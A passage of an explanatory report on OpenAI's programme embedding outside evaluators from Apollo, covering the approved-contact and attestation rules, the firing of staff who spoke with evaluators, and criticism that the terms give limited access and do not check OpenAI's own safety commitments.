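If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

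*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator Zvi, quotes an unusual use of attestation in Apollo's terms. Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule could prevent mistakes, since an employee may be misinformed. But when Apollo has only the employee's word, it can publish the finding only with a self-issued attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

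Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October, OpenAI fired three staff members for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, their former colleagues might now hesitate to volunteer information to Apollo.

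Zvi reports that all three former employees regard the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise, and agrees with them. The published terms support this view. They offer a six-week visit with a list of approved contacts and without access to internal messages. That is much less access than an employee has, though much more than most outside testers had a year earlier.

Zvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The projects also leave the hospital's questions about a particular release mostly unanswered. OpenAI says the first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, so the hospital could not learn from a favourable Apollo report whether Apollo had examined the model the hospital uses.
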